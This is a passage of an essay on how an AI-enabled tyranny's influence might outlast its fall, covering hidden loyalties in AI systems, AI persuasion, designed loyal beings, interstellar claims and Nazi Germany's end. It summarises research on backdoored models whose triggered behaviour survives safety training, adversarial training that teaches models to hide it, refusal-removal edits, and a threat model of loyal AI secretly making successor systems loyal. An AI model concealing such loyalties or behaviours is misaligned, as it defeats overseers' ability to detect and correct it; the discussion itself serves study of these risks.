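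Suppose a successor inherited 20 AI systems, each with a different hidden loyalty, and had a 58% chance of uncovering each one. Its chance of uncovering all 20 would be 0.58²⁰, or about 1 in 50,000. Its odds would be much better if the regime had derived all 20 systems from a single model, as developers often do, because the systems would probably share one loyalty, which the successor would need to uncover only once.

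Some slants also appear only under certain conditions. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, asked a model from the American company NVIDIA whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The model gave a 91% probability to answering yes when the question was in the simplified characters used in mainland China, but only 6% when it was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Statements about other countries showed no such gap. The training text is a likely source, since Ko also found that simplified-script web pages about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as traditional-script pages. A tester who used only one script would have missed the slant or assumed it appeared in both.

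### Removing the loyalty

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained AI models to misbehave when given a particular trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety methods. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts that the behaviour survived. Adversarial training, which provokes a model into misbehaving and then corrects it, even taught the models to hide the behaviour better.

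Methods have improved since then. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. In one model, the hint turned 70.3% of otherwise correct answers into the planted wrong one. Retraining on honest answers cut this to 5.9%, but after that kind of retraining, the cheating was often easy to bring back with further training. Their own method, which starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for returning to a good one, cut the rate to 2.0%. Its effect was also usually harder to undo, though in a smaller model, retraining on honest answers held up better against heavy retraining on the cheating data.

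He and colleagues also treated a model that had learned to write insecure computer code and, as a side effect, gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting that a bored user take expired medicines. Their method had its clearest advantage on this model. Political loyalty would presumably be more like this than like the cheating, because it could affect answers on any subject and no single cue would set it off. But the method needs examples of the model's bad answers, and a loyalty that appeared only when the ruler's heir gave an order might never produce any. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the same difficulty for the regime's own testers, who may be unable to produce some inputs that the system can recognise. The paper suggests supervising a system whenever something unprecedented happens, or reading its internal workings directly.

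A bad behaviour may also stop without being gone. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) criticises earlier methods for leaving this open, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews an argument that safety training often puts a "wrapper" around what a model can do and leaves the abilities underneath intact. Ko's study shows how this might look to a successor government. Hobbyists make "uncensored" versions of open models by deleting the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals. Ko, who is a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested such a version of Qwen, a Chinese model. It no longer refused any question about the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and its answers moved towards Taiwan's position. Yet it still affirmed in English and in both Chinese scripts that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. A four-sentence instruction at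 the start of a conversation brought it almost completely round to Taiwan's position, but the next operator could delete four sentences. (Ko has a political stake in the question and tested only two pairs of heavily compressed models.)

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, as a substantial part of what the model learned. People who hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can currently edit some of it. A regime that expected this could make the editing harder. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) suggests that developers might protect a behaviour from removal by dispersing it through the model's structure during training.

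Successors could instead train new systems, but even using older text would not keep out the regime's influence if the new systems also learned from the regime's systems. Developers often train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek-R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it. The danger is greater if the old systems build the new ones. Forethought's report on coups describes how a company's head could have loyal AI workers make the next generation secretly loyal, and how that generation could do the same to the one after. A successor government would unknowingly run this risk if it asked the regime's AI systems to design their own replacements. If the regime had ruled only one country, its successor could buy systems from abroad. The successor to a worldwide regime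 might have to start with simple tools that people could check themselves, while the old systems might still be running the hospitals and the power grid.

### Whether a machine can be wronged

If the regime's AI systems have no experiences, changing or deleting them wrongs nobody. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that they might be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. It says that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, though it might be possible to design AI systems that these methods would not harm. If the regime's systems are moral patients, retraining a loyal one to remove an aim it would have kept begins to look like forcibly changing a person's values.

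Successors unsure whether the systems matter morally could shut them down and keep the saved copies, leaving the decision to people who know more. This takes few resources and is kinder than deletion if the systems do matter. But it also preserves what supporters of the old order would need to restore it. The stronger the regime's system of enforcement was, the harder it is to justify keeping a working copy. One compromise would be to keep the systems that worked as clerks and tutors and delete the one that interpreted the constitution, although if any of them had interests, that one presumably had as good a claim to be kept as the rest.

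### People whom AI persuaded

There is better evidence on human beliefs. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a political issue in writing, typically for 14 minutes, with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included world champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. Of the people who initially opposed the position it argued for, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

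The researchers surveyed 2,782 of these people again five to ten months later. The AI had initially shifted their views by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and 1.9 points of that shift remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate trial, the AI had persuaded people to give much more to charity than canvassers had, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

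An earlier trial, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36–42% of the effect remained after one month. About 15% remained after ten months in the later trial, when almost nothing would have been left if the effect had kept fading at its first-month rate. The loss therefore seems to be fast at first and then much slower. Between one and ten months, the effect halved roughly every six months. At that pace, the remaining 1.9 points would fall below a tenth of a point in a little over two years. This estimate is rough because it compares different trials with different models, and the remaining effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Still, if a regime had only one conversation with each citizen, the effect would disappear soon after the regime fell.

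A regime would have decades to persuade its citizens. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes a little closer to that timescale than shorter studies, since the same people discussed one topic with an AI over four weeks, but no ethical trial could put children in the care of an AI tutor that taught them to revere a dictator. The nearest evidence comes from Nazi schooling. Surveys still detected its effect half a century later, and families and neighbours could either reinforce or resist it. An AI tutor that knew each child well and never tired might have more influence than a Nazi schoolteacher, or children might learn to ignore it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that studies almost never measure the psychological process behind a change of opinion, although that process may strongly affect how long the change lasts. Without knowing the process, researchers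 cannot safely extrapolate from 14 minutes of persuasion to 14 years of it.

People may not be able to tell that AI persuaded them with falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of inaccurate claims a conversation partner made, whether AI or human, was almost unrelated to people's sense that the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). A successor government would do better to check the regime's records, if they survived, than to ask people, because the records would show what its systems had told each person.

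To undo the persuasion, the successor could wait, allow open argument, and correct the falsehoods it could prove. Accuracy helps less than one would hope, since the number of checkable claims a persuader made in the trials predicted its success better than the number of accurate ones. The successor would also have the regime's persuasive tools and might be tempted to use them to talk people out of their loyalty. Doing so secretly would repeat the regime's offence, even if the message were better. It seems permissible to argue with people who know who is speaking and can walk away.

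One kind of help would let citizens reach their own conclusions. In a trial with 400 people, reported in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation with an AI raised participants' intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. The effect was moderate and just as large two weeks later. Two weeks is short, though, given what happened to political opinions over ten months, and people who are humble about their beliefs may still never examine them.

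### Beings made to support the regime

The loyalty of beings whose preferences the regime had designed would be easy to detect, since they would have no reason to hide it. It would be harder to say what that loyalty replaced, because they would have no earlier self to return to. A person who began supporting the regime at thirty, by contrast, would have held other opinions before then, and may have left letters that record them or friends who remember them.

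It might be technically possible to remove the loyalty from digital beings, whose preferences depend on code or weights that others can edit. Removing it from biological people would require knowledge of the brain that nobody has. Either would probably refuse the change. If the regime's designers were competent, they would have made these beings want to stay loyal, and the beings would find an offer to remove their loyalty as sinister as a parent would find an offer to remove their love for their children.

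A successor government that forcibly altered citizens or AI systems designed to be loyal would, like the regime, be choosing what other minds should want. Even if the regime had no right to install the loyalty, removing it would not reverse the wrong the way returning a stolen painting does. The altered being would become somebody else, chosen by the new government, and the person who would have existed without the regime would still not exist. Where these beings threaten nobody, it seems more defensible to leave them as they are and offer the change to any who want it.

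The successor government must then rely on time. It can stop creating citizens designed to be loyal and forbid those who already exist to design their own children, though many parents who were not designed would want the same law to apply to everyone or to no one. Among humans, the loyalty would die out with the generation that had it, apart from what parents pass on in the ordinary way. Digital beings need not age or die, so their loyalty would not fade over time, unlike every belief instilled by a regime that historians have been able to study.

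### Grounds for doubting all this

A sceptic could accept everything above and still think the danger is small. Persuasion fades, and outside a paid survey few people will spend 15 minutes being argued with. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the number of people a message reaches usually matters more than how persuasive it is, and that fixed attitudes and limited attention have held back lasting changes of opinion. AI systems are also easier to replace than officials. A new government can't dismiss the whole civil service without losing its staff's experience, but it can copy the files, train a new model and switch the old one off. Nobody has made a person with chosen preferences, and MacAskill's argument assumes enough technology to do it.

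The sceptic has a strong case about persuasion in a country with a free press. Under a dictatorship, people have less choice about what they hear. A state could put its AI in every school and phone, and the limits that Hackenburg and colleagues describe would matter much less. They also found that an AI was much less persuasive when it had to write short messages at human speed, doing no better than trained debaters. Much of its power therefore comes from the number of claims it makes, which a regime could supply without limit. It is unclear whether people would take in any of these claims after ten years.

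The sceptic's best argument is that a new government could replace the loyal AI systems, provided that some country or archive outside the old regime's control can supply clean ones. This argument is weaker after a worldwide regime. It also assumes that the new government can do without AI systems during the changeover, and a government that came to power in a famine might keep the old ones running for years.

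The sceptic is right about designing humans, but developers already routinely choose the dispositions of AI systems. Nobody knows whether such systems are beings with interests. Present training methods are also imprecise. For example, training a model to write insecure code can unintentionally lead it to recommend expired medicines. While training has such large side effects, a ruler who ordered perfectly loyal subjects would probably get something else, and some of them might become dissidents.

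### A free vote for the old order

Suppose that after the regime falls, its successors hold an honest election and a majority votes to bring it back, most of them because they sincerely want it.

Whether a fallen regime returns to power by election may depend on who can vote. Imagine a country of 10 million people born in the usual way, 30% of whom want the regime restored, and 5 million designed beings who all do. Restoration wins by 8 million votes to 7 million if everyone votes, but loses by 7 million to 3 million if the designed beings can't. Excluding them would deny a voice to beings who may have as much at stake as anyone, but including them would let a ruler win elections after his fall by creating loyal voters beforehand. Even if the regime made no new beings, it might have shaped what all 10 million people want.

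Philosophers discuss a milder version of this problem, which they call adaptive preferences: preferences people form in response to the options they have. In *Sour grapes* (2016), the reissue of a study from 1983, Jon Elster starts from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks so only because he expects not to get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him, even though he loses nothing by going without if justice consists in satisfying people's wants. Elster also argues that this theory of justice gives no guidance in the extreme case where people come to want whatever they get, because any policy would then satisfy them. He treats that case as a theoretical limit, but a ruler who designed his subjects would have made it real, and could point to their approval whatever he did to them.

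Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes two objections to adaptive preferences. Elster objects that they are not autonomous. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum object on different grounds, because they judge a society by its people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and to be. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's idea concerns only how a preference forms and includes no objective standard of well-being. Elster's objection would therefore apply even to loyalty to a good government, if that loyalty had formed in the wrong way. Nussbaum would ask what the voters would be able to do under the regime they had chosen.

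Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, admits that her approach overrides some sincere wishes, because her list of central capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves. She softens the paternalism by requiring only that people have these capabilities, not that they use them, so a woman must be able to own property or take a job but need not do either. In the freed country, this approach would let loyal citizens live as the regime had taught them and honour its founder, as long as anyone could stop. It would not let a majority give up everyone's political rights.

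There is also a good case against discounting votes because of how people acquired their opinions. A government that does this can discount any vote it dislikes, and successors who had just won a war would be especially poor judges. *In defense of adaptive preferences (2009)*, by Donald Bruckner, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the good ones can be identified by the person's own appraisal. This seems right for people whom AI persuaded or schooled, if they have had years to hear the other side, as the East Germans did. The successor government should then accept their verdict on taxes, religion or the role of the state. But a competent designer would make beings who also approved of their own loyalty on reflection, so they would all pass Bruckner's test whether the regime was kind or monstrous.

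Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two roles of a vote, which is both evidence about what is good for the voters and an exercise of their right to decide. The votes of beings designed to be loyal don't provide that evidence, because they would have voted the same way however badly the regime had treated them. It is less clear that their design removes their right to decide. People raised to be devout still have a say in their own lives, and a designed being that can reason and suffer has some claim to the same, though not to rule over the 7 million who voted the other way.

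If a majority votes to restore the old order, a cautious successor government could carry out most of what they asked for but refuse to make any of it permanent. It could repeat the vote after ten years and again later. Delay would let the effects of short-term persuasion fade and allow the young to hear other views, but it would not change citizens or AI systems that were designed to be loyal. The strongest reason to refuse an irreversible restoration is that it would bind people who had no vote, including the voters' own later selves. This reason applies equally to a population that no regime has shaped. Someone would still have to enforce the refusal against a majority that kept voting for the old order, and if the successor gave that job to loyal AI systems, it would be creating an AI-enforced constitution of its own.

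## Space claimed while the regime ruled

If a regime sent settlers or self-copying machines to other stars while it ruled, they could still hold territory there long after it fell. A radio message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun, and a ship takes longer. That territory would be out of the next government's reach, unlike Cambodia's villages, Germany's universities or even a loyal AI system in a government office.

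On Earth too, territorial gains have outlasted the regimes that made them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Russia, which grew about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. The tsars are gone, but modern Russia owes much of its power to the land they took. Russia's neighbours could try to retake some of that land, and they sometimes succeeded. The worry about space is that nobody could retake a star system without using more resources than it was worth.

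### The cost of sending a probe

Two Oxford researchers, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), made the best-known estimate of what such a claim would require. *Eternity in six hours* estimates the energy needed to send a self-copying machine to every galaxy that a ship from Earth could ever reach. The machine would land on an asteroid, build copies of itself from the rock and then build whatever else its makers wanted. They allowed 30 grams for a machine with an AI and working arms, because an acorn weighs about a gram and contains everything needed to make an oak.

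The energy would come from the Sun. The proposal starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which would power the mining of material for more panels. Those would go into orbit around the Sun and power more mining. On the proposal's assumptions, this growth would use up Mercury in about 31 years, with most of it mined in the last four. Electromagnetic guns would then launch the probes, so each probe would need fuel only to slow down on arrival.

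A probe that brakes with nuclear fission could travel at 50% of the speed of light, and such probes could reach about 116 million galaxies. Launching them all would take half an hour of the panels' output. With fusion, probes could travel at 80% of light speed and reach 762 million galaxies, using six hours of output. With antimatter, they could travel at 99% and reach 4.1 billion galaxies, using a little over two hours. These figures assume that the panels capture a third of the sunlight and that half of the energy reaches the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg also account for collisions with dust, which would destroy so many of the fastest probes that the two send 40 to each galaxy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a lower figure, under a minute of sunlight for 10 billion probes, but it counts only the minimum kinetic energy of one-kilogram probes.

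The result depends heavily on the self-copying machine weighing only 30 grams. A more conservative design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes, and launching that machine would take between 938 and 11,400 years of the Sun's entire output, depending on which of the three speeds is used. A regime that lasted a century could not finish, but a century of that output would still be enough to reach about a tenth of the 116 million galaxies, and 1% of it would be enough to reach over 100,000. Nobody has built a self-copying machine of either size, and Armstrong and Sandberg say it is easier to show that physics permits such a machine than to estimate when anyone could build one.

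### Holding a star system

In his Forethought essay on lasting effects, MacAskill considers several ways of dividing up the stars. Under "finders keepers", whoever reaches a star system first owns it. An auction would favour the richest bidder, and a committee might adopt a mistaken principle of fair shares. Under a worldwide tyranny, all three methods would leave the regime in control of the stars, because it alone would reach new systems, have the money to bid for them and sit on the committee.

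Whether that allocation would last depends on whether space warfare favours the defender. One argument that it does is that invaders have to brake. A rocket that must stop when it arrives has to carry fuel for braking, plus more fuel to slow that fuel down. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a fusion probe must set out weighing 13.6 tonnes to stop a 30-gram payload from 80% of light speed. At the same ratio, a 1,000-tonne warship would set out weighing about 450 million tonnes. A settler faces the same equation but can bring 30 grams to an empty system and build the rest there, while an invader has to bring enough to defeat an industry that is already running. Braking would also reveal the invader, because the exhaust points at the target. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reprints a passage by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks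 a large fleet would be visible for thousands of years as it slowed down.

An attacker might try to destroy instead of invade. In 2026 Rob Wiblin, a broadcaster at 80,000 Hours, went through Millidge's analysis for the case of two civilisations that each fill a galaxy. A laser fed by every star in one galaxy could deliver about 10³⁵ watts to a target in the next. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the laser could do it in a thousandth of a second. But the attacker would have to aim using light 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it could hit only things whose position was predictable that far ahead, such as planets. Missiles could steer as they approached, but the light from their launch would arrive first. If they travelled at 90% of light speed, the defender would have roughly a quarter of a million years' warning, and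 a small push from a laser would be enough to make them miss.

Even a successful attacker might gain nothing. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes that settled systems are inviolable because the defenders could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with less than it used in the attack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that distance slows trade and communication, which removes reasons to attack, and that defenders could surround a star with dust that would destroy anything arriving near the speed of light.

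Much of this weakens at the distances that would matter soon after a tyranny fell. A missile fired between galaxies gives a quarter of a million years' warning, but one launched from ten light years away gives about thirteen months at 90% of light speed and 37 days at 99%. Wiblin also limits the conclusion to mature civilisations that have scattered among moving habitats. A young colony on one planet would be about as exposed as the Earth is now.

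A successor government probably could destroy the regime's first colonies. But this would kill everyone in them, including people born there who never chose the regime, and the government would have to settle the ruins from scratch. Defence dominance means that capturing a settlement in usable condition takes more resources than the settlement would provide, even if an attacker can destroy it.

### Chasing a probe

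The alternative is for a successor to arrive first. If the regime launches a probe at speed *v* and a successor launches a faster one 100 years later at speed *u*, both measured as fractions of light speed, the first probe has a lead of 100*v* light years. The second gains *u* − *v* light years on it every year, so it catches up 100*v*/(*u* − *v*) years after its launch.

If the regime's spacecraft left Earth at 0.5 of light speed and a pursuer followed 100 years later at 0.99, the pursuer would start 50 light years behind and gain 0.49 light years each year. It would catch up after about 102 years, roughly 101 light years from Earth, and would be first to reach any star beyond that point. If the regime's spacecraft travelled at 0.9 of light speed, the chase would last 1,000 years and cover 990 light years. At equal speeds, the pursuer would never catch up.

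Sandberg uses a working figure of 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources per cubic light year. If that is treated as one star for every 250 cubic light years, there are about 17,000 stars within 101 light years and perhaps 16 million within 990, out of about 250 billion in the Milky Way. A regime that launched at half the speed of light and fell a century later would therefore be sure of reaching only a tiny part of the galaxy first, as long as its successor could immediately launch at 99% of the speed of light.

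Slower probes would leave almost no legacy. A probe launched at 1% of light speed with a century's head start would be overtaken in about two years by one launched at 50%. People who plan interstellar missions have long worried about being overtaken. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, mentions a 1944 short story in which a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds it already full of people who left later. Heller found that top speeds doubled about every 15 years between a steam locomotive of 1804 and the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that rate, waiting for a faster ship means arriving sooner, unless the present ship could make the trip in about 22 years or less. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls this problem a postulate, not a law, because relativity means that progress in speed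 must eventually stop.

The outcome then depends on how close the regime came to the highest practical speed. If it launched probes at 0.99 of light speed and its successor managed 0.999, the successor's probes would catch up after 11,000 years, well inside our own galaxy, and every other galaxy would go to the successor. By Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket equation, each antimatter probe would need nearly thirty times as much energy, and dust would destroy more of them, but a successor with the Sun's output could probably supply enough energy. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a speed advantage of about one billionth of light speed makes up for a one-year delay. Making up for a century's delay would take an advantage of only about one ten-millionth.

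On the other hand, dust and radiation limit how fast probes can travel, and engineering is unlikely to remove that limit. Once both sides' probes reached it, any remaining head start would be permanent. Sandberg infers that rivals with good prospects should wait until their technology is mature, while a weaker group is tempted to launch early and in secret. A tyranny that expected to fall would be in the weaker group's position. Its rulers might have little time left to improve their probes, and they would lose nothing by launching the ones they had.

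A successor could also be short of fuel. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a target 200 light years away. The richer group goes directly at 0.83 of light speed and arrives in 240 years. The poorer group would take 361 years to go directly at 0.55 of light speed, but it can arrive in 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. A successor that started behind might want to do the same, but the regime would already have claimed the nearby stars.

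Overtaking the regime's probes would also create a political problem. A new government would have to send out its own probes as soon as it could, perhaps while it was still burying the dead and arranging its first election. It would have no time to ask everyone else how to divide the stars, even though the purpose of the launch was to stop one group from claiming them.

### Calling a probe back

A radio message travels faster than any ship, so the successor might try to stop the probes instead of racing them. If the message leaves 100 years after the launch, it takes 100*v*/(1 − *v*) years to reach the probe, where *v* is the probe's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The table gives the time each method takes, counted from the day the successor acts.

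| Speed of the regime's probe | Chase at 0.99 of light speed | Message at light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 of light speed | about 102 years | 100 years |
| 0.9 | 1,000 years | 900 years |
| 0.99 | never | 9,900 years |

These times apply to a probe still in flight. A probe travelling at half the speed of light to a star 50 light years away would land 100 years after launch, just as the successor sent its message. The message would arrive 50 years later, which is longer than Armstrong and Sandberg allow for dismantling Mercury, so the settlers could already have their own industry. If the star were 300 light years away, the message would reach the probe 200 years after launch, when the probe still had 400 years to travel.

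Even a message that reached a probe could not bring it back if the probe carried only enough fuel to slow down. The message could only make it land and do nothing, or accept new orders when it arrived.

The colony also has to be willing to accept a new government's orders. A regime that feared being overthrown could build probes that ignored any message without its secret key, and settlers designed to be loyal might treat news of its fall as a trick. But rulers who blocked all later instructions would also lose the power to correct their own mistakes. In the scheme MacAskill describes for Forethought, the first machines to arrive build a radio telescope to receive further orders. If the regime kept that channel open and its successor captured the key, the successor could command the colony, or at least get messages through to it.

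Ordinary human settlers could hear an order and still refuse it. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* compares the problem to ancient government, when orders traveled only as fast as a messenger could run. Spanish officials in the Americas, months away from their king, answered royal orders they thought unsuitable with the formula "I obey but do not comply." The king could eventually replace them, but a government whose replacement official would take 100 years to arrive has a much weaker threat. Sandberg concludes that no common rule can be enforced over great distances. Only rules agreed before departure are sure to have reached everyone.

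### What a successor would inherit in law

The main existing rule is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II forbids any country to appropriate outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or in any other way. Under Article VIII, the country that registered a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and the people in it, and being in space does not change who owns the craft, even if it was built on another world. Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

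A tyrant's claim to own a star would therefore be void, but his title to his probes would be valid. On Earth a new government normally takes over its predecessor's rights and duties, however it came to power. Costa Rica tried to escape this rule after Federico Tinoco, who had seized power in 1917, fell two years later. His successors annulled his contracts, and Britain took up the case of a bank and an oil company that had dealt with him. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, held in 1923 that Tinoco's government had really governed and so could bind the country. Taft still rejected both British claims, because the bank had known that its money was for Tinoco's own use and the oil concession broke the constitution in force when it was granted.

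By that reasoning, a successor would inherit the regime's probes, with the legal authority to order them to stop and possibly the liability for damage they did. It could also give up the regime's claims. In 1939 a Nazi expedition flew over part of Antarctica and dropped metal darts marked with swastikas to support a German claim, which no German government pursued after the war. That claim was easy to abandon because nobody lived there, but a colony in space would be harder to give up. If the regime had ruled the whole world, no other state would have existed to enforce the treaty against it, and its successors would have to decide among themselves whether the treaty still applied.

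The law is least settled on private claims. A 2015 American law lets citizens own resources they extract in space but disclaims sovereignty over the places those resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Signatories to the Artemis Accords hold that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. The United States and seven partners signed the accords in 2020, and dozens of countries have since joined. The accords aren't binding, and neither China nor Russia has joined.

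The treaty leaves much unsettled as of 2026. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, calls the American position very permissive and says it is unclear which private uses would break the treaty. The question has become more practical because SpaceX said in February 2026 that it would build a city on the Moon first, with an uncrewed landing as early as 2027, according to the Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City*. The institute campaigns for private land claims and reads the treaty as leaving room for them, but some lawyers think a country cannot give its citizens a title that it may not hold itself. Patton's *Paying for Permission* (2026) finds that it is still unresolved who may extract and sell space resources, and how long that right would last. Global Security Review notes that the treaty is older than the idea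 of space mining, so it has no rules on access to sites or limits on extraction.

Opinions differ on whether to fill the legal gap quickly. Nadolny (2026), in *Who Will Own the Future?*, expects no large settlement until international law recognises private property beyond Earth. MacAskill would welcome the delay, because he wants to put off large claims until people have thought about how to share space. He suggests that any new space law could make travel beyond the solar system depend on international agreement, which few negotiators would bother to oppose now. Such a clause would hardly restrain a ruler who had already broken his own constitution. But if it were in force before he took power, his grants to friends and allies would be invalid from the start, like Tinoco's oil concession, and a successor could cancel them without compensation.

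### Forced labour in Peru

No fallen regime has left a colony around another star, so the nearest evidence is about land on Earth. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish rulers of Peru and Bolivia ran a forced-labour system called the mita. More than 200 Andean communities had to send a seventh of their adult men, in rotation, to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell examined whether the mita still had effects about two centuries after its abolition.

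Only communities inside the mita area had to send men, so Dell compared districts on either side of its boundary, using a 2001 household survey and a 2005 census of schoolchildren's heights. She limited the comparison to a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up are much the same on both sides, and where Spanish tribute records from just before the mita show no clear difference. Households in the former mita districts consumed about 25% less than those outside, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher.

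Dell attributes the difference to who owned the land. The Spanish state limited large estates, or haciendas, inside the mita area because their owners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, landowners established haciendas and used their influence to get roads built. The mita districts still have fewer roads, and their farmers are more likely to grow food only for themselves. Dell is therefore comparing the mita districts with places that had haciendas, whose labourers were often badly treated, and not with a Peru that Spain had never conquered. As in Cambodia, the comparison also misses any harm done on both sides of the boundary, for example when men fled to escape the draft.

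The mita burdened people, whereas a claim in space would exclude them, so the 25% can't be used to estimate how much a claimed star would harm anyone. But the mita makes it easier to believe that such a claim could last. Since 1812 no law has stopped families from crossing the old boundary or governments from building roads on the poorer side, yet the gap lasted. A colony light years away would have no such migration or outside investment to weaken the claim.

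Peru's haciendas are probably a closer parallel. These private claims to land were made under an empire and survived the country's independence in the 1820s by well over a century. A military government began to break them up in 1969, which it could do because its officials could reach them. Mines and factories that a tyranny had built on the Moon or in the asteroid belt would be more like the haciendas than like claims around another star, since orders from Earth would arrive within an hour and ships could follow within years.

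### Doubts about the whole scenario

Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres a second, and at that speed it would take some 75,000 years to cover the distance to Alpha Centauri. Heller calculates that spacecraft would reach 1% of light speed in about 112 years if speeds kept growing as they have since 1804. A tyranny that began this century and lasted fifty years might therefore never get a probe out of reach. MacAskill expects advanced AI to shorten the wait drastically, and an AI-enabled tyranny would by definition have such AI or something close to it. But it would still need to develop self-copying machines and braking engines and build a large industry in space before it fell, and a regime that could do all that would be unusually hard to bring down.

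The evidence on who would win a fight is also thin. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that there is no standard treatment of the question and that popular accounts favour whoever strikes first. Analysts disagree about Earth orbit, the only part of space where armies operate. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that new weapons, easier movement and better tracking all help the attacker, while Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, thinks the belief in an attacker's advantage is mistaken and is driving an arms race. Satellites are close together and follow predictable paths, so neither argument applies directly to stars. MacAskill points out that castles and trenches each gave defenders the advantage until someone invented a way past them. His argument requires the defender's advantage to last until there is nothing important left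 to invent, and nobody can know now what those last inventions would be.

Holding territory does not by itself preserve the regime. Unless the settlers' loyalty was fixed by design, their descendants could become as different from the founders as modern Siberians are from the tsars' Cossacks. The regime's lasting effect would then be on who lives there. Whether that counts as damage depends on what would have happened without the regime. Some other group might have claimed the same stars and perhaps behaved no better, or nobody might have gone for a thousand years.

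The amount of space the regime claimed matters more than any of this. If it reached only the 17,000 stars within 101 light years, other people would still have nearly all of the 250 billion in this galaxy, and its legacy would be a small share of the whole, however badly it treated the inhabitants of its part. If it had probes travelling at the speed limit to every reachable galaxy, almost nothing would be left to claim. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, once the panels were in place, a few hours of launching would separate these two outcomes, so when the regime fell could matter far more than how long it ruled.

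## Germany in 1945: a regime ended by war

If the date of a regime's fall can matter so much, its enemies have a reason to hasten that fall by force. Germany had started the war, but Allied armies hastened the Nazi regime's fall this way, completely overrunning the country by May 1945. In the last weeks, Hitler ordered the country's destruction, but his own officials largely prevented it.

### The last ten months

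Historians estimate that the Second World War, including the war in Asia, killed from about 60 million to more than 80 million people. According to WW2 Gravestone's *estimated war dead world war ii*, 22 to 25 million of the dead were soldiers, and the Soviet Union lost 26.6 million soldiers and civilians. Much of the toll came from Germany's invasions of its neighbours and its murder of about 6 million Jews, a figure given in EBSCO's *Casualties of World War II*, rather than from the effort to remove Hitler. The regime was responsible for those deaths whether or not anyone fought it.

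Deaths in the final phase of the war give a better idea of the human toll of ending the regime. By July 1944 the western Allies were ashore in Normandy and the Red Army had shattered the centre of the German front in the east, so Germany was very likely to lose. Of the 5.3 million German soldiers who died in the war, about 2.6 million died in its last 15%, between then and May 1945. That was about 260,000 a month, compared with fewer than 50,000 a month before. The historian Rüdiger Overmans, whose count appears in *Weapons and Warfare*, puts the deaths in the last four months alone at about 1.23 million. Air raids also killed more German civilians late in the war. An estimate in *German casualties in World War II* gives 111,000 deaths from 1940 to 1943, and 311,000 in 1944 and 1945.

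Nobody has a reliable total for the deaths in those months. By the official Soviet count, the Red Army had about 800,000 dead and missing in 1945. The concentration camps held more than 700,000 prisoners that January, and perhaps a third died before the Allies reached them, many on forced marches. An armistice in the summer of 1944 would probably have spared several million people.

### Why the regime fought on

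In July 1943, two weeks after the Allies landed in Sicily, Italy's Fascist Grand Council voted against Mussolini, and the king had him arrested the next day. Germany had no such council and no king. The historian Ian Kershaw, in *The End* (2011), gives this as the main reason Germany fought on. Hitler had built a state in which every powerful man answered to him personally and competed with the others for his favour, so even those who knew the war was lost had no meeting where they could say so.

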